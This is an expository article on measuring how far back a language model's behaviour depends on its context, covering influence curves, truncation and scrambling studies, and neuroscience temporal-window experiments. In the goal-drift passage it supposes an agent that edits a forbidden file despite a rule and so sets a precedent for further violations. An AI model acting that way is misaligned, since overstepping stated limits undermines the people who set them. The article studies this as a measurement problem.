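# Measuring how far back in its context a language model's behaviour depends

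## What it means for behaviour to depend on earlier context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants write by repeatedly choosing a next piece, appending it and computing again. Agents, which are models that run in a loop, issue commands to a computer and take in the results, work the same way. A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, from the opening instruction to the last word it wrote. The effect of that text on what comes next ranges from large to none, depending on the part. Researchers measure how the effect changes with distance back in the text, partly with methods from neuroscience, where people had already asked how much of the recent past affects a brain region's response.

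### Tokens, probabilities and attention

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take as input at once. Only text inside the window can directly affect the next token, and some of that text may have no effect.

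For any context $x$ the model outputs a probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the next-token distribution $p(\cdot \mid x)$. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model compares the final position's hidden state with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. That gives one score $z_v$ per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

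$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Information moves between positions through attention. At position $t$, an attention head (each layer has several) computes a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones, $\sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, u_s$, where $u_s$ is a vector computed from the hidden state at position $s$. The weights $a_{t,s}$ are never negative and sum to one. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token instruction followed by 9,900 other tokens would get one percent of the total. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) bases its account of how a prompt's influence fades on this arithmetic.

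Attention weights alone don't show how far back a model's behaviour depends on its context. Trained models concentrate their weights, often on the first token, which can receive a large share while contributing nothing specific to its content. The weights do carry some information. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared the attention each token receives in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with how strongly the model's outputs respond to a slight perturbation of that token. The rank correlation averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. But they removed the average trend over position before computing it, so the agreement concerns which words matter and doesn't establish how far back their influence extends.

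### Dependence as a counterfactual

A firmer definition starts from a change. Take a context, replace the text at distance $d$ back from the end, leave everything else as it was, and see how far the next-token distribution moves. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, worked in this way with an older type of network, altering the earlier words only when they tested the model and never when they trained it. Written as a formula, the influence curve is

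$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x^{(d)})\big) \Big]$$

where $x^{(d)}$ is the context with the replacement made, $D$ is some distance between two distributions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over texts and replacements.

Two choices of $D$ are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$, and runs from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

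$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac12 \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$: it is symmetric, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under $p$.

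In this made-up example, the vocabulary has three words, and the text describes a woman's habits and ends "she ordered a cup of". The last two columns compare each changed version with the original.

| Context | tea | coffee | water | TV | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Changed 20 tokens back | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Changed 400 tokens back | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

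For the change at 20 tokens, total variation is ½(0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. The midpoint of the two distributions is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Their divergences from the midpoint are 0.0268 and 0.0239, and the average of these, 0.025, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

"Tea" is the most likely word in all three rows, so recording only the model's top choice would show no dependence at either distance. *ProvenAI* (2026), on tracing answers to their evidence, gives a similar example where the output word stays the same even though the distribution shifts by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.092.

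The table also shows that the rate of fading depends on the choice of $D$. Between 20 and 400 tokens, total variation falls tenfold and Jensen-Shannon divergence falls about eightyfold, because for small shifts the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Taking the square root of the divergence reduces its fall to ninefold, close to that of total variation. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this square root, which is also a metric. Published curves with different $D$ are not comparable without this correction.

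Neither total variation nor Jensen-Shannon divergence tracks what a reader would call an important change. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) points out that total variation gives the same value when 5 percent of the probability moves among unlikely tokens and when it moves off the most likely token, though only the second threatens the answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguishes the two cases but can give the harmless one a higher value. Starting from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), moving 0.05 from the second token to the third gives a divergence of about 0.013, while moving 0.05 from the first to the second gives about 0.003.

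Influence can also be measured for all tokens beyond distance $d$ together. Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, defines it as the average total variation between a prediction that uses all the visible text and one that omits tokens farther away than $d$. (These models fill in blanks using text on both sides, but the definition also works for models that use only earlier text.) Measuring tokens together can give the opposite impression of a text from measuring them one at a time. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, found that the influence of word order, per token, falls roughly as $1/d$ out to about 1,000 tokens. Any single distant word therefore has very little influence, but the tokens from 100 to 1,000 back contribute about as much in total as those from 10 to 100, because there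 are ten times as many of them and each has about a tenth of the influence.

Averages can also hide rare exceptions. Sheriff's test of a trained model found that influence decayed exponentially on average but not in the worst case. For a rule such as "never delete the backups", the rare worst case matters more than the average.

It is hard to change one passage and leave everything else as it was. Deleting a passage also shortens the text, and *IHDec* (2026), a paper on conflicting instructions in long conversations, warns that changes in length, position or the distribution of attention can each change the output. Replacing the passage with another of equal length avoids some of these effects, but the result then depends on the replacement. For example, replacing "Wednesday" with "Thursday" tests a narrower dependence than substituting a random sentence. The model's reply can also introduce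 differences, because if the altered context changes the first word, every later word follows different text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) therefore scores the same reply, token by token, under both contexts.

### Available, retrievable, influential, persistent

People conflate several claims when they say that a model "still has" an early piece of text. Suppose the first message to a coding agent includes the rule "do not change anything in the tests folder", and the agent has since read and written 50,000 tokens.

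The rule is available to the model if it still lies inside the context window. Counting tokens is enough to check this, but not to show whether the model's behaviour depends on the rule. The LSTM that Khandelwal and colleagues studied had all the preceding words as input, yet it predicted almost as well from only the last 200 or so.

The rule is retrievable if the agent answers correctly when a user asks which folder is off limits. But the question itself reminds the model of the subject at the end of the context, so a correct answer does not show what the model does at a step where nobody asks.

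The rule shapes behaviour if, without anyone asking about the rule, replacing it with a different one changes what the agent does next. The influence curve measures this kind of dependence. Influence has to be measured when the rule is relevant to what the agent is doing. When the agent is editing a file far from the tests folder, the rule should have no effect, so an influence of zero there doesn't indicate a failure.

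Finally, early text can leave a difference in the hidden states that persists and can be detected by an outside observer, but does nothing useful. Xiang tested a Qwen model with random weights, which has learned nothing and cannot follow instructions. A one-character change to its prompt was still detectable in the hidden states 512 tokens later, but in the trained version of the same model it was not. A longer-lasting trace therefore does not prove that a model uses its context better. Barenholtz also separates influence from persistence, stating that the $1/d$ curve describes predictive influence and does not imply any lasting internal representation.

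Neuroscience has separate terms for influence and persistence. The temporal receptive window of a brain region is the length of time before a response within which input can affect that response. Researchers estimated it by scrambling stories and films at coarser and finer scales and recording which regions responded differently. The intrinsic timescale is how long a region's activity stays correlated with itself. Most studies report the delay at which the activity's autocorrelation (the signal's correlation with a time-shifted copy of itself) has dropped to a set level, such as one half, while some fit an exponential curve and report the decay constant. The intrinsic timescale can be computed without changing the input, so on its own it is evidence of persistence but not of influence.

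### Direct and text-carried influence

Suppose an agent's first instruction is to write in French, and 2,000 tokens later it is still writing in French. The output alone doesn't show whether the instruction still directly affects each new word, or whether it affected only the first sentence and the agent then continued in French because the preceding text was French.

We can separate them by varying the instruction and the intervening text independently. The invented numbers below give the chance that the next word is French.

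| | Last 2,000 tokens in French | Last 2,000 tokens in English |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: write French | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Instruction: write English | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Comparing entries down a column isolates direct influence, because the text stays fixed while the instruction changes. The fixed text placed after both instructions is called a shared continuation. Comparing entries along a row isolates text-carried influence, because the instruction stays fixed while the text changes. The direct influence is 0.02 with French text and 0.29 with English text. An instruction can therefore appear to have almost no direct influence when the text already follows it, but still have a noticeable influence when the text does not. A measured direct influence is always specific to a particular continuation.

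Xiang has evidence that a prompt's language persists largely through the text the model generates. In one test, small models wrote freely from prompts in one of two languages, and a simple classifier guessed the prompt's language from word counts in a short window of the output. After 512 tokens, it was right 81 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84 percent for Pythia-160m, compared with 50 percent by chance. By then, the classifier could no longer recover single-word details, paraphrases or genre. When Xiang instead placed the same human-written text after both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language in the hidden states faded about as fast as the trace of one changed word. The free-writing test used only three scenes, with 32 runs per prompt, so the percentages are rough.

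The earlier text does not always keep the model writing in the same language. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen runs switched language partway through. In another experiment, Xiang told a chat-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to "answer only in French" and had it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31 percent of the samples were entirely in French, but this rose to 94 percent when Xiang increased the attention weights on the instruction. Such a large increase suggests that the later French depended on the instruction as well as on the earlier French.

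A small direct influence on each token can also accumulate. Xiang proves a limit on how much the prompt can shift each next token once the text is fixed, but notes that this limit applies to each token separately and does not rule out a cumulative effect. If an instruction shifts every choice by one part in a thousand, the chance that it alters at least one of the next 2,000 tokens can reach 86 percent. After the first altered token, the difference is part of the text from which the model predicts later tokens.

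Dependence on earlier context matters in long tasks because an agent usually gets its goal once, at the start, and its context then fills with tool outputs, error messages and its own notes. Researchers call an agent's movement away from its goal over a long run goal drift, and they now test for it directly. Xiang suggests that constraints stated once at the start of a long run erode in the same way as a persona set at the start of a chat, which other researchers have seen drift within a few turns. This is plausible, but Xiang's own experiments tested small models writing text, not agents. The remedy depends on how the goal influences behaviour. If the goal acts directly, restating it near the end of the context or giving it more weight should help. If it acts through the agent's record of its earlier steps, those steps encourage similar ones, including bad ones. For example, an agent that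 has edited one forbidden file now has a precedent in its context for editing others.

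## Removing or scrambling earlier text and measuring the loss

If a system's behaviour depends on older input, removing or scrambling that input should change what the system does. Neuroscientists applied this test to films and spoken stories, and machine-learning researchers apply it to text, where they measure how much worse a model's predictions become.

### Scrambled films and stories

In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of people watching silent films. Each film ran forwards, backwards, or in shuffled pieces of roughly 4, 12 or 36 seconds, and the researchers showed the same version more than once.

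The experiment measured whether a brain region responds the same way each time the same film is shown. If a region responds only to what is on screen at that instant, shuffling the film also shuffles the region's activity, but a second showing of the shuffled film produces the same activity again. A region that responds to the plot may need half a minute of intact film. If the film is shuffled in 4-second pieces, that region's activity during the second showing looks little like its activity during the first. The correlation between showings is the region's response reliability. Its temporal receptive window is roughly the shortest piece length that still gives a reliable response.

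Early visual areas responded reliably to every version. The superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus responded reliably only when about 12 seconds of film were intact, and the temporal parietal junction, the posterior lateral sulcus and the frontal eye field only when about 36 seconds were. The strength of the response would not have revealed this, because activity was about as strong when the films ran backwards, and sometimes stronger, as Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008) point out in *The Arrow of Time*.

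In 2011 Lerner, Honey and colleagues, in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, did the same with speech. They took a seven-minute recording of a man telling a story on stage and cut it into 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs, which lasted 0.7, 7.7 and 38 seconds on average. They shuffled the pieces at each size, and they also played the recording backwards. Eleven people heard each version. This time the researchers compared listeners with one another, using

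$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}\big(r_k(t),\; \bar r_{-k}(t)\big)$$

where $r_k(t)$ is the activity over time at one spot in listener $k$'s brain and $\bar r_{-k}(t)$ is the average activity at that spot in everyone else. To decide which values of $R$ were significant, they compared them with correlations from artificial signals that had the same frequencies but no shared timing.

| Region | Shortest intact piece that gave a reliable response |
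|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | None needed; reliable even backwards |
| Neighbouring superior temporal gyrus | A word (0.7 s) |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | A sentence (7.7 s) |
| Temporal parietal junction, precuneus | A paragraph (38 s) |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | The whole story |

These windows are known only as ranges. The temporal parietal junction needs more than a sentence and no more than a paragraph, so its window is between about 8 and 38 seconds, and the experiment used no pieces of intermediate length. The labels also depend on a cutoff. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* counts a spot as short-window if the correlation across viewers exceeds 0.2 in every version of a film, including one cut into pieces of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds. A lower cutoff would put more spots in that group.

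A brain region can respond reliably to a scrambled story and still depend on a long stretch of past input. Suppose a region's activity is a running average of loudness over the last 30 seconds. Everyone who hears the same scrambled story would produce the same average, so the analysis would assign the region a short window. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte raise a related question about what a window means. It might be the length of the pattern a neuron responds to, or the period over which the neuron keeps signalling that a much shorter pattern has occurred.

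Lerner and colleagues ran a second analysis that deals with part of this. They put the activity recorded during the scrambled story back in story order and correlated it with activity during the intact story. A running average would match poorly, because its response to each sentence would include traces of the previous one. Early auditory cortex matched in every condition. The sentence-scale region matched once its sentences were back in order, so its response to a sentence hardly depended on the sentence before. The temporal parietal junction matched only for reordered paragraphs, and the medial prefrontal cortex did not match in any condition. Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity and blurs short events, so the researchers had to leave out the 46 percent of sentences that were shorter than 6 seconds.

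Duration is also confounded with content, because longer pieces contain more of it. Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz (2026), in *Time points or plot points*, separated the two with frames from *Forrest Gump*. They drew the frames from either single camera shots or whole scenes and showed them at a constant rate in segments of 4, 12 or 36 seconds, so that a shot and a scene could last equally long. Both the segment's duration and whether it came from a shot or a scene affected which brain areas the viewers engaged. Lerner and colleagues had expected something like this. They note that a sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed is still intelligible, so windows should depend more on the amount of information than on the number of seconds. Distance in tokens reflects information better than distance in seconds, but it still treats a hundred tokens of boilerplate as equal to a hundred tokens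 of argument.

In *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context*, Hasson recalls that the 2008 paper went through more than ten rounds of revision, as critics objected to such uncontrolled material. Other laboratories have since studied the hierarchy with scalp recordings and with electrodes on the brain. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a simulated version of the experiment. A team trained a recurrent language model, used its internal features to predict each listener's brain activity, and then fed the model 100 scrambled versions of a new story, far more than anyone could play to people in a scanner.

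### The truncation curve

A language model is easier to test than a brain. The same text gives the same probabilities every time, apart from rounding, so nobody has to estimate reliability. The text itself also supplies a score, because the tester knows which word actually came next. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the target tokens and keep them fixed. Barenholtz, for example, takes 30 tokens from the middle of each document.
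2. Give the model only the last $c$ tokens before the target. Repeat with larger values of $c$, usually doubling each time: 1, 2, 4 and so on.
3. At each $c$, record the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the $n$ target tokens:

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p\big(w_i \mid x_{-c},\, w_{<i}\big)$$

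4. Plot $L(c)$ and find where it flattens, by a rule fixed in advance. One such rule takes the smallest $c$ whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss with full context.

Here $x_{-c}$ is the last $c$ tokens before the target and $w_{<i}$ is the part of the target already read. Many papers report perplexity, $e^{L}$, instead of $L$. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A common variant of step 2 keeps the context at its full length but scrambles or replaces everything more than $c$ tokens before the target.

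The idea is older than language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it, and concluded that their uncertainty stopped falling once they had seen about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a curve in which uncertainty keeps falling indefinitely, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of letters seen.

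The classic measurement for neural networks is by Khandelwal and colleagues. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and stores everything it retains in a state of fixed size. They dropped, shuffled and replaced earlier words in two standard collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Besides the limit of about 200 tokens, they found a sharp change at about 50. Word order mattered a great deal within the most recent sentence, but shuffling words more than 50 tokens back made no difference. They concluded that the network retained only the rough topic from that far back.

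Early results on transformers, the attention-based networks behind current models, were similar, even though transformers don't have to compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found that shuffling the words within distant sentences, or deleting everything except the nouns, removed less than 15 percent of the usable information. Sun and colleagues (2021), cited by Vakilian and colleagues, found that only a small fraction of tokens benefit from context beyond 2,000 tokens.

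More recent curves keep falling past the point where Shannon thought they would flatten. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured loss against context length with four transformers of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, averaged over 30,000 passages, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. The curves for three of the models were almost identical beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth, a small model the researchers trained themselves on at most a hundredth as much data, had a higher loss overall, but its curve had the same shape within its shorter context window. Results for encyclopedia articles were similar to those for web text, while the loss on poetry seemed to level off.

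Ten thousand characters is about 2,100 tokens at the 4.8 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues report for web text. Sun and colleagues found that most of the benefit was gone at roughly that distance.

The way Scheibner and colleagues built the curve also has a weakness. A transformer predicts every position of a passage in a single run, so averaging the loss at position $c$ over many passages gives $L(c)$ with little compute. They used this method, so their targets change along with the context length. Their web passages all begin within 100 characters of the start of a document. The short-context end of that curve therefore comes from the openings of web pages and the long-context end from text much farther in, which might be easier to predict for other reasons. For the encyclopedia, they also cut passages from the middle of long articles, and that curve kept falling too, so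 position in the document is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Using the same targets at every context length would settle the question, but it would require a separate run for each length.

### Most tokens need little context

Vakilian and colleagues asked how much context each single token needs. The Minimal Context Length of a token $t$ is the shortest stretch of preceding text from which the model predicts $t$ correctly and with some confidence:

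$$\mathrm{MCL} = \min\{\, \ell : \; t \text{ is the top prediction from the last } \ell \text{ tokens, and } p_1 - p_2 \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens, and $\delta$ is 0.2. Suppose a government report mentions the River Severn once, and 4,000 tokens later has the words "the flood defences along the". Given only the last 32 tokens, the model may predict "coast". If it ranks "Severn" first by a clear margin only when the context includes the earlier mention, the Minimal Context Length at that point is about 4,000 tokens.

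Vakilian and colleagues tried this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six collections, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They sampled 100 positions from each of 100 documents per collection. At each position, they started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the context until the prediction passed. They report in one place that 75 to 80 percent of tokens passed with at most 96 tokens of context, and in another that 80 to 90 percent did. The 96-token figure depends partly on the step size, because for the long documents they added 64 tokens at a time, so 32 and 96 were the first two lengths they tried.

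This is consistent with a loss that still falls at 2,000 tokens, because the average can improve even when the predictions of most tokens do not. Suppose that going from 100 to 1,000 tokens of context makes no difference to 95 of every 100 tokens, and cuts the loss on the other five from 6 to 2 because they are names or terms that appeared earlier. The average loss then falls by 0.2, and perplexity falls by 18 percent.

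The definition also leaves out any gain made after a token passes. If more context raises the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, its loss drops by 0.59 but its Minimal Context Length stays the same. The researchers also kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, because they wanted to use the model as a stand-in for the language itself. This excludes every token the model found hard, and some of those may be hard because they depend on something far back.

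Scheibner and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of gain by looking at the model's uncertainty at each position as well as the average. As context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the uncertainty of the rest slowly fell. The two changes contributed about equally to the drop in average uncertainty.

A stricter test gives longer distances. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much context the model needs before its whole next-token distribution is close to the one it produces with the full context. They measured the difference by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With a tolerance of 0.2, short contexts were still the most common, though less so. With a tolerance of 0.1, many settings had a large group of positions that needed little context and another that needed nearly all the text. This split appeared mostly in the shorter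 documents.

### Reach changes within a sentence

Reach also depends on where in a sentence the target falls, which an average over positions hides. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured this with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B in English and Chinese. They took 100-word inputs, kept the last 1 to 20 words intact, and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the earlier words. Their measure, the local-prediction deficit, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's prediction from the damaged input and its prediction from all 100 original words.

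The deficit shrank as the intact window grew, dropped sharply once the window covered the whole current sentence, and hardly changed after that. The drop came ten words later when the target was the sixteenth word of its sentence than when it was the sixth. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no such drop, so the drop comes from training.

The cue was mostly punctuation. When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark, the drop almost disappeared, even though the grammar and meaning still showed where the sentence began. When they kept the punctuation but made the sentences meaningless by replacing the nouns and verbs with random ones, the drop shrank but remained. Commas followed by a conjunction produced a clear drop in Chinese. In English the drop was weak for Qwen2.5 and absent for GPT-2, perhaps because a comma in Chinese more often separates complete sentences.

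They also ran a small version with 100 people, who continued Chinese articles in which the earlier text was either intact or random. The participants' answers also showed a drop, but it was weaker and came one word before the window reached the boundary. Liu and Ding suggest that people can infer where a sentence starts without seeing the mark.

The main experiment used a context of 100 words, so it can't show what happens at 2,000 tokens, though Liu and Ding report consistent results with larger models and a longer context. The results imply that a measurement on chat transcripts or code, where line breaks and brackets mark many of the boundaries that full stops mark in prose, could have a different shape from one on prose.

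### Subtracting a scrambled baseline

More context can lower the loss even when it contains nothing specific that the target depends on. Barenholtz showed this by drawing tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, so that no token depended on any other, and running the usual procedure. Raw perplexity still fell with context along an approximate power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The slope was about −1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and −1.34 for Mistral-7B, similar in size to the slope for real text.

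This is probably because every random token is evidence that the text is random. With no context, the model predicts ordinary prose and gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability. As random tokens accumulate, its predictions approach equal probability for every token, which is the best possible prediction for such a sequence. Each new token adds slightly less evidence than the last, which produces a smooth decline that looks just like fading long-range dependence.

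To remove this effect, Barenholtz measured everything twice, once with the context in order and once with the same tokens scrambled. For two successive context lengths $c_{i-1}$ and $c_i$, the gain per added token is

$$m(d) = \frac{\mathrm{ppl}(c_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ppl}(c_i)}{c_i - c_{i-1}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{c_{i-1}\,c_i}$$

and the contextual persistence function is the difference between the two versions, $P(d) = m_{\text{ordered}}(d) - m_{\text{scrambled}}(d)$. In this invented example, the context grows from 128 to 256 tokens, so $d$ is about 181:

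| Text | Context | Perplexity at 128 | Perplexity at 256 | Gain per token | $P(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Ordered | 20.00 | 18.40 | 0.0125 | |
| Real | Scrambled | 60.00 | 59.68 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Random | Ordered | 200,000 | 187,200 | 100 | |
| Random | Scrambled | 200,000 | 187,200 | 100 | 0 |

Shuffling a random sequence gives another random sequence. The two curves therefore coincide on average, and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing, however large the raw gain was. In the experiment, $P(d)$ was indeed near zero at every distance on the random sequences.

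On real text a clear signal remained. Barenholtz used 449 documents from ten collections, including novels, news, talks and spontaneous speech, in languages from six families. The exponent averaged 1.04 and ranged from 0.75 for Turkish talks to 1.31 for French ones. Some of that spread is noise from scrambling each document only once, and averaging over 20 scrambles lowered the French figure considerably. The same procedure found almost no signal in human DNA, using a model trained on DNA. In proteins it found long-range influence but no clean power law. So the procedure doesn't produce a $1/d$ curve for every kind of sequence.

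The exponent is less certain than the existence of the signal. Successive tenfold bands of distance contribute equally only if the exponent is exactly 1. When Barenholtz used log-probability instead of perplexity, the mean exponent rose to 1.18, which means each band contributes only about two thirds as much as the next nearer band.

For the baseline, Barenholtz scrambles the whole revealed context, including the words nearest the target. Increasing the context from 512 to 1,024 scrambled tokens therefore adds distant words, but also moves many nearby words farther away and puts distant ones in their place. This can make the scrambled prediction worse, and $P(d)$ then includes that harm as if it were a benefit of distant word order.

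Barenholtz avoided this in another experiment by scrambling one distant band at a time and leaving all the nearer text intact. Order within the band still helped at every distance, but the benefit faded faster, with an exponent near 1.3 and a downward curve. With an exponent of 1.3, each tenfold band contributes about half as much as the next nearer one. He concludes that distant text helps as part of an ordered whole, not through the arrangement of any one stretch. That may be right, but the displacement of nearby words in the original experiment would also make its curve shallower than the band-by-band one, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

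Shuffling the order of sentences while keeping each one intact does almost all of its damage within the last 100 tokens. The advantage of intact sentences over individually shuffled words fades much more slowly and accounts for most of the effect of order at long range. This partly agrees with Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), who also found that fine order matters mostly nearby. But word order beyond 50 tokens didn't affect their LSTM's predictions, whereas it still gives Llama-3.1-8B some benefit at several hundred.

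Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time. About 90 percent of removals within the last 32 tokens made the prediction worse, compared with 55 to 60 percent beyond 500 tokens. He takes this to suggest that influence is spread broadly over the earlier text. But removing a sentence with no real influence would presumably make the prediction slightly worse about half the time by chance, so a figure of 55 percent is possible even if most distant sentences have no effect.

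The scrambled baseline also matters for the falling curves of Scheibner and colleagues, who did not subtract one. They do have a separate check that needs no language model. In web text, characters thousands of positions apart are still slightly correlated, and their mutual information falls roughly as distance to the power −0.12. The long-range structure is therefore in the text, but it could still come from a shared topic or format, which the model identifies more accurately as it reads. Scheibner and colleagues consider this possibility and calculate that, once the topic is known, the remaining uncertainty would have to be under half a bit per character, which is very low for words related only by topic.

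### What the loss mixes together

The loss falls with more context only if the earlier text contains information that helps predict what follows and the model uses it. If the loss stays flat, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the curve does not show which.

The loss curve depends on both the model and the text. Scheibner and colleagues tested their own model on the same kind of text at several stages of training. Its loss at short context lengths soon stopped improving, while its loss at long ones kept falling. With the model held fixed, poetry and web text gave different curves, but the researchers could not tell whether poems have less long-range structure or the models had been trained on too few of them. Barenholtz treats his $1/d$ curve as a property of language and points to the agreement between Llama and Mistral. But those two models share an architecture and both learned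 from human text, so they could have the same weaknesses. It is safer to compare models on the same text. If one improves with context beyond 2,000 tokens and another does not, the earlier text contained useful information that the second model failed to use.

The average change in loss over many documents can also understate how much a model depends on early text, because cases where that text improves predictions cancel against cases where it worsens them. For example, an early mention of the wrong person's name can make the model assign that name a higher probability 500 tokens later, which increases the loss even though the output depends on the early text. Divergence measures like Liu and Ding's count both kinds of effect.

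Like any deletion, truncation shifts token positions. It also makes the text seem to start in the middle of a thought. Some of the extra loss may come from these changes rather than the missing information. Vakilian and colleagues preserve the positions by supplying the whole text and blocking attention to the earlier part. But this also blocks the first token, where many attention heads put much of their weight, and hides the title and opening that show what kind of document it is.

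Replacing the earlier text also preserves token positions, but the result depends on the replacement text. In Liu and Ding's tests, the drop at the sentence boundary was consistently larger when the earlier words were shuffled or random than when they were missing. An estimate of reach is therefore much better supported when removal, scrambling and replacement give similar results than when it comes from only one of them.

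## Swapping earlier text and measuring the change inside the system

The loss describes only a model's final output, to which every layer has contributed. To find how far back one part of a system depends on its input, researchers change the input and record that part's response. The part may be a neuron, a patch of cortex under an electrode, or a unit of a language model (one of the numbers in a hidden state). The result is an integration window, which describes how heavily the part's response weights past input at each distance.

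### Temporal context invariance

Scrambling experiments cannot measure the integration window of much of the auditory cortex. Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multiscale integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex* that primary auditory cortex responds similarly to intact sounds and to sounds scrambled in 30-millisecond pieces, even though it integrates over more than 30 milliseconds. They developed another method, temporal context invariance. They place the same segment of sound in different surroundings and find the segment length at which the surroundings stop affecting the response.

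Suppose a neuron responds to the last 100 milliseconds of sound. If a segment lasts 250 milliseconds, then late in the segment the neuron responds only to that segment, and its response is the same whatever came before. If the segment lasts 60 milliseconds, the last 100 milliseconds always include sound from outside it, so the response can always depend on the surrounding sound.

The researchers recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of 18 people with epilepsy. The procedure has five steps:

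1. Cut natural sounds into segments, doubling the length each time, here from 31 milliseconds to 2 seconds.
2. For each length, play the same segments in two random orders, so that every segment has different neighbours in each.
3. Line up the responses at the start of each segment. At each delay after the start, correlate the responses in one order with those in the other, across all segments. This cross-context correlation starts near zero and rises as the shared segment fills the window.
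4. Repeat a sequence in the same order and compute the same correlation. Because the context is now identical, this gives the noise ceiling, the highest value the recording allows.
5. Find the shortest segment for which the cross-context correlation reaches the ceiling. That length is approximately the window.

One noisy data point could spoil step 5, so Norman-Haignere and colleagues fitted a window to all lengths and delays at once. They assumed a single-humped shape, the Gamma distribution. If a share $w$ of the window's weight falls on the shared segment and a share $\beta_i$ on each neighbouring one, the predicted correlation is

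$$r = r_{\text{ceiling}} \cdot \frac{w^2}{w^2 + \sum_i \beta_i^2}$$

The width of a window here means the shortest interval that contains 75 percent of its weight. Across 190 electrodes, the median width was 84 milliseconds close to primary auditory cortex, 152 milliseconds farther out and 281 milliseconds farthest away. Only electrodes with windows longer than about 200 milliseconds responded selectively to categories such as speech and music.

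The method locates a compact window well, but it could miss weak influence spread over many earlier segments because the formula squares each segment's weight. Suppose half of a window's weight falls on the shared segment and the other half is spread evenly over 50 earlier segments. The predicted correlation is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 50 × 0.0001), or 98 percent of the ceiling, which is hard to distinguish from complete invariance in a noisy recording.

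### Windows that do not stretch with the sound

Such an electrode averages over thousands of neurons, so it can't show whether each neuron has a fixed window. Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues applied the method to individual neurons in ferrets in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* (2025). Almost every neuron that responded reliably to sound had a segment length beyond which the surrounding sounds hardly changed its response. The windows ranged from about 15 to 150 milliseconds, with a median of 31 milliseconds in primary auditory cortex and 54 milliseconds outside it.

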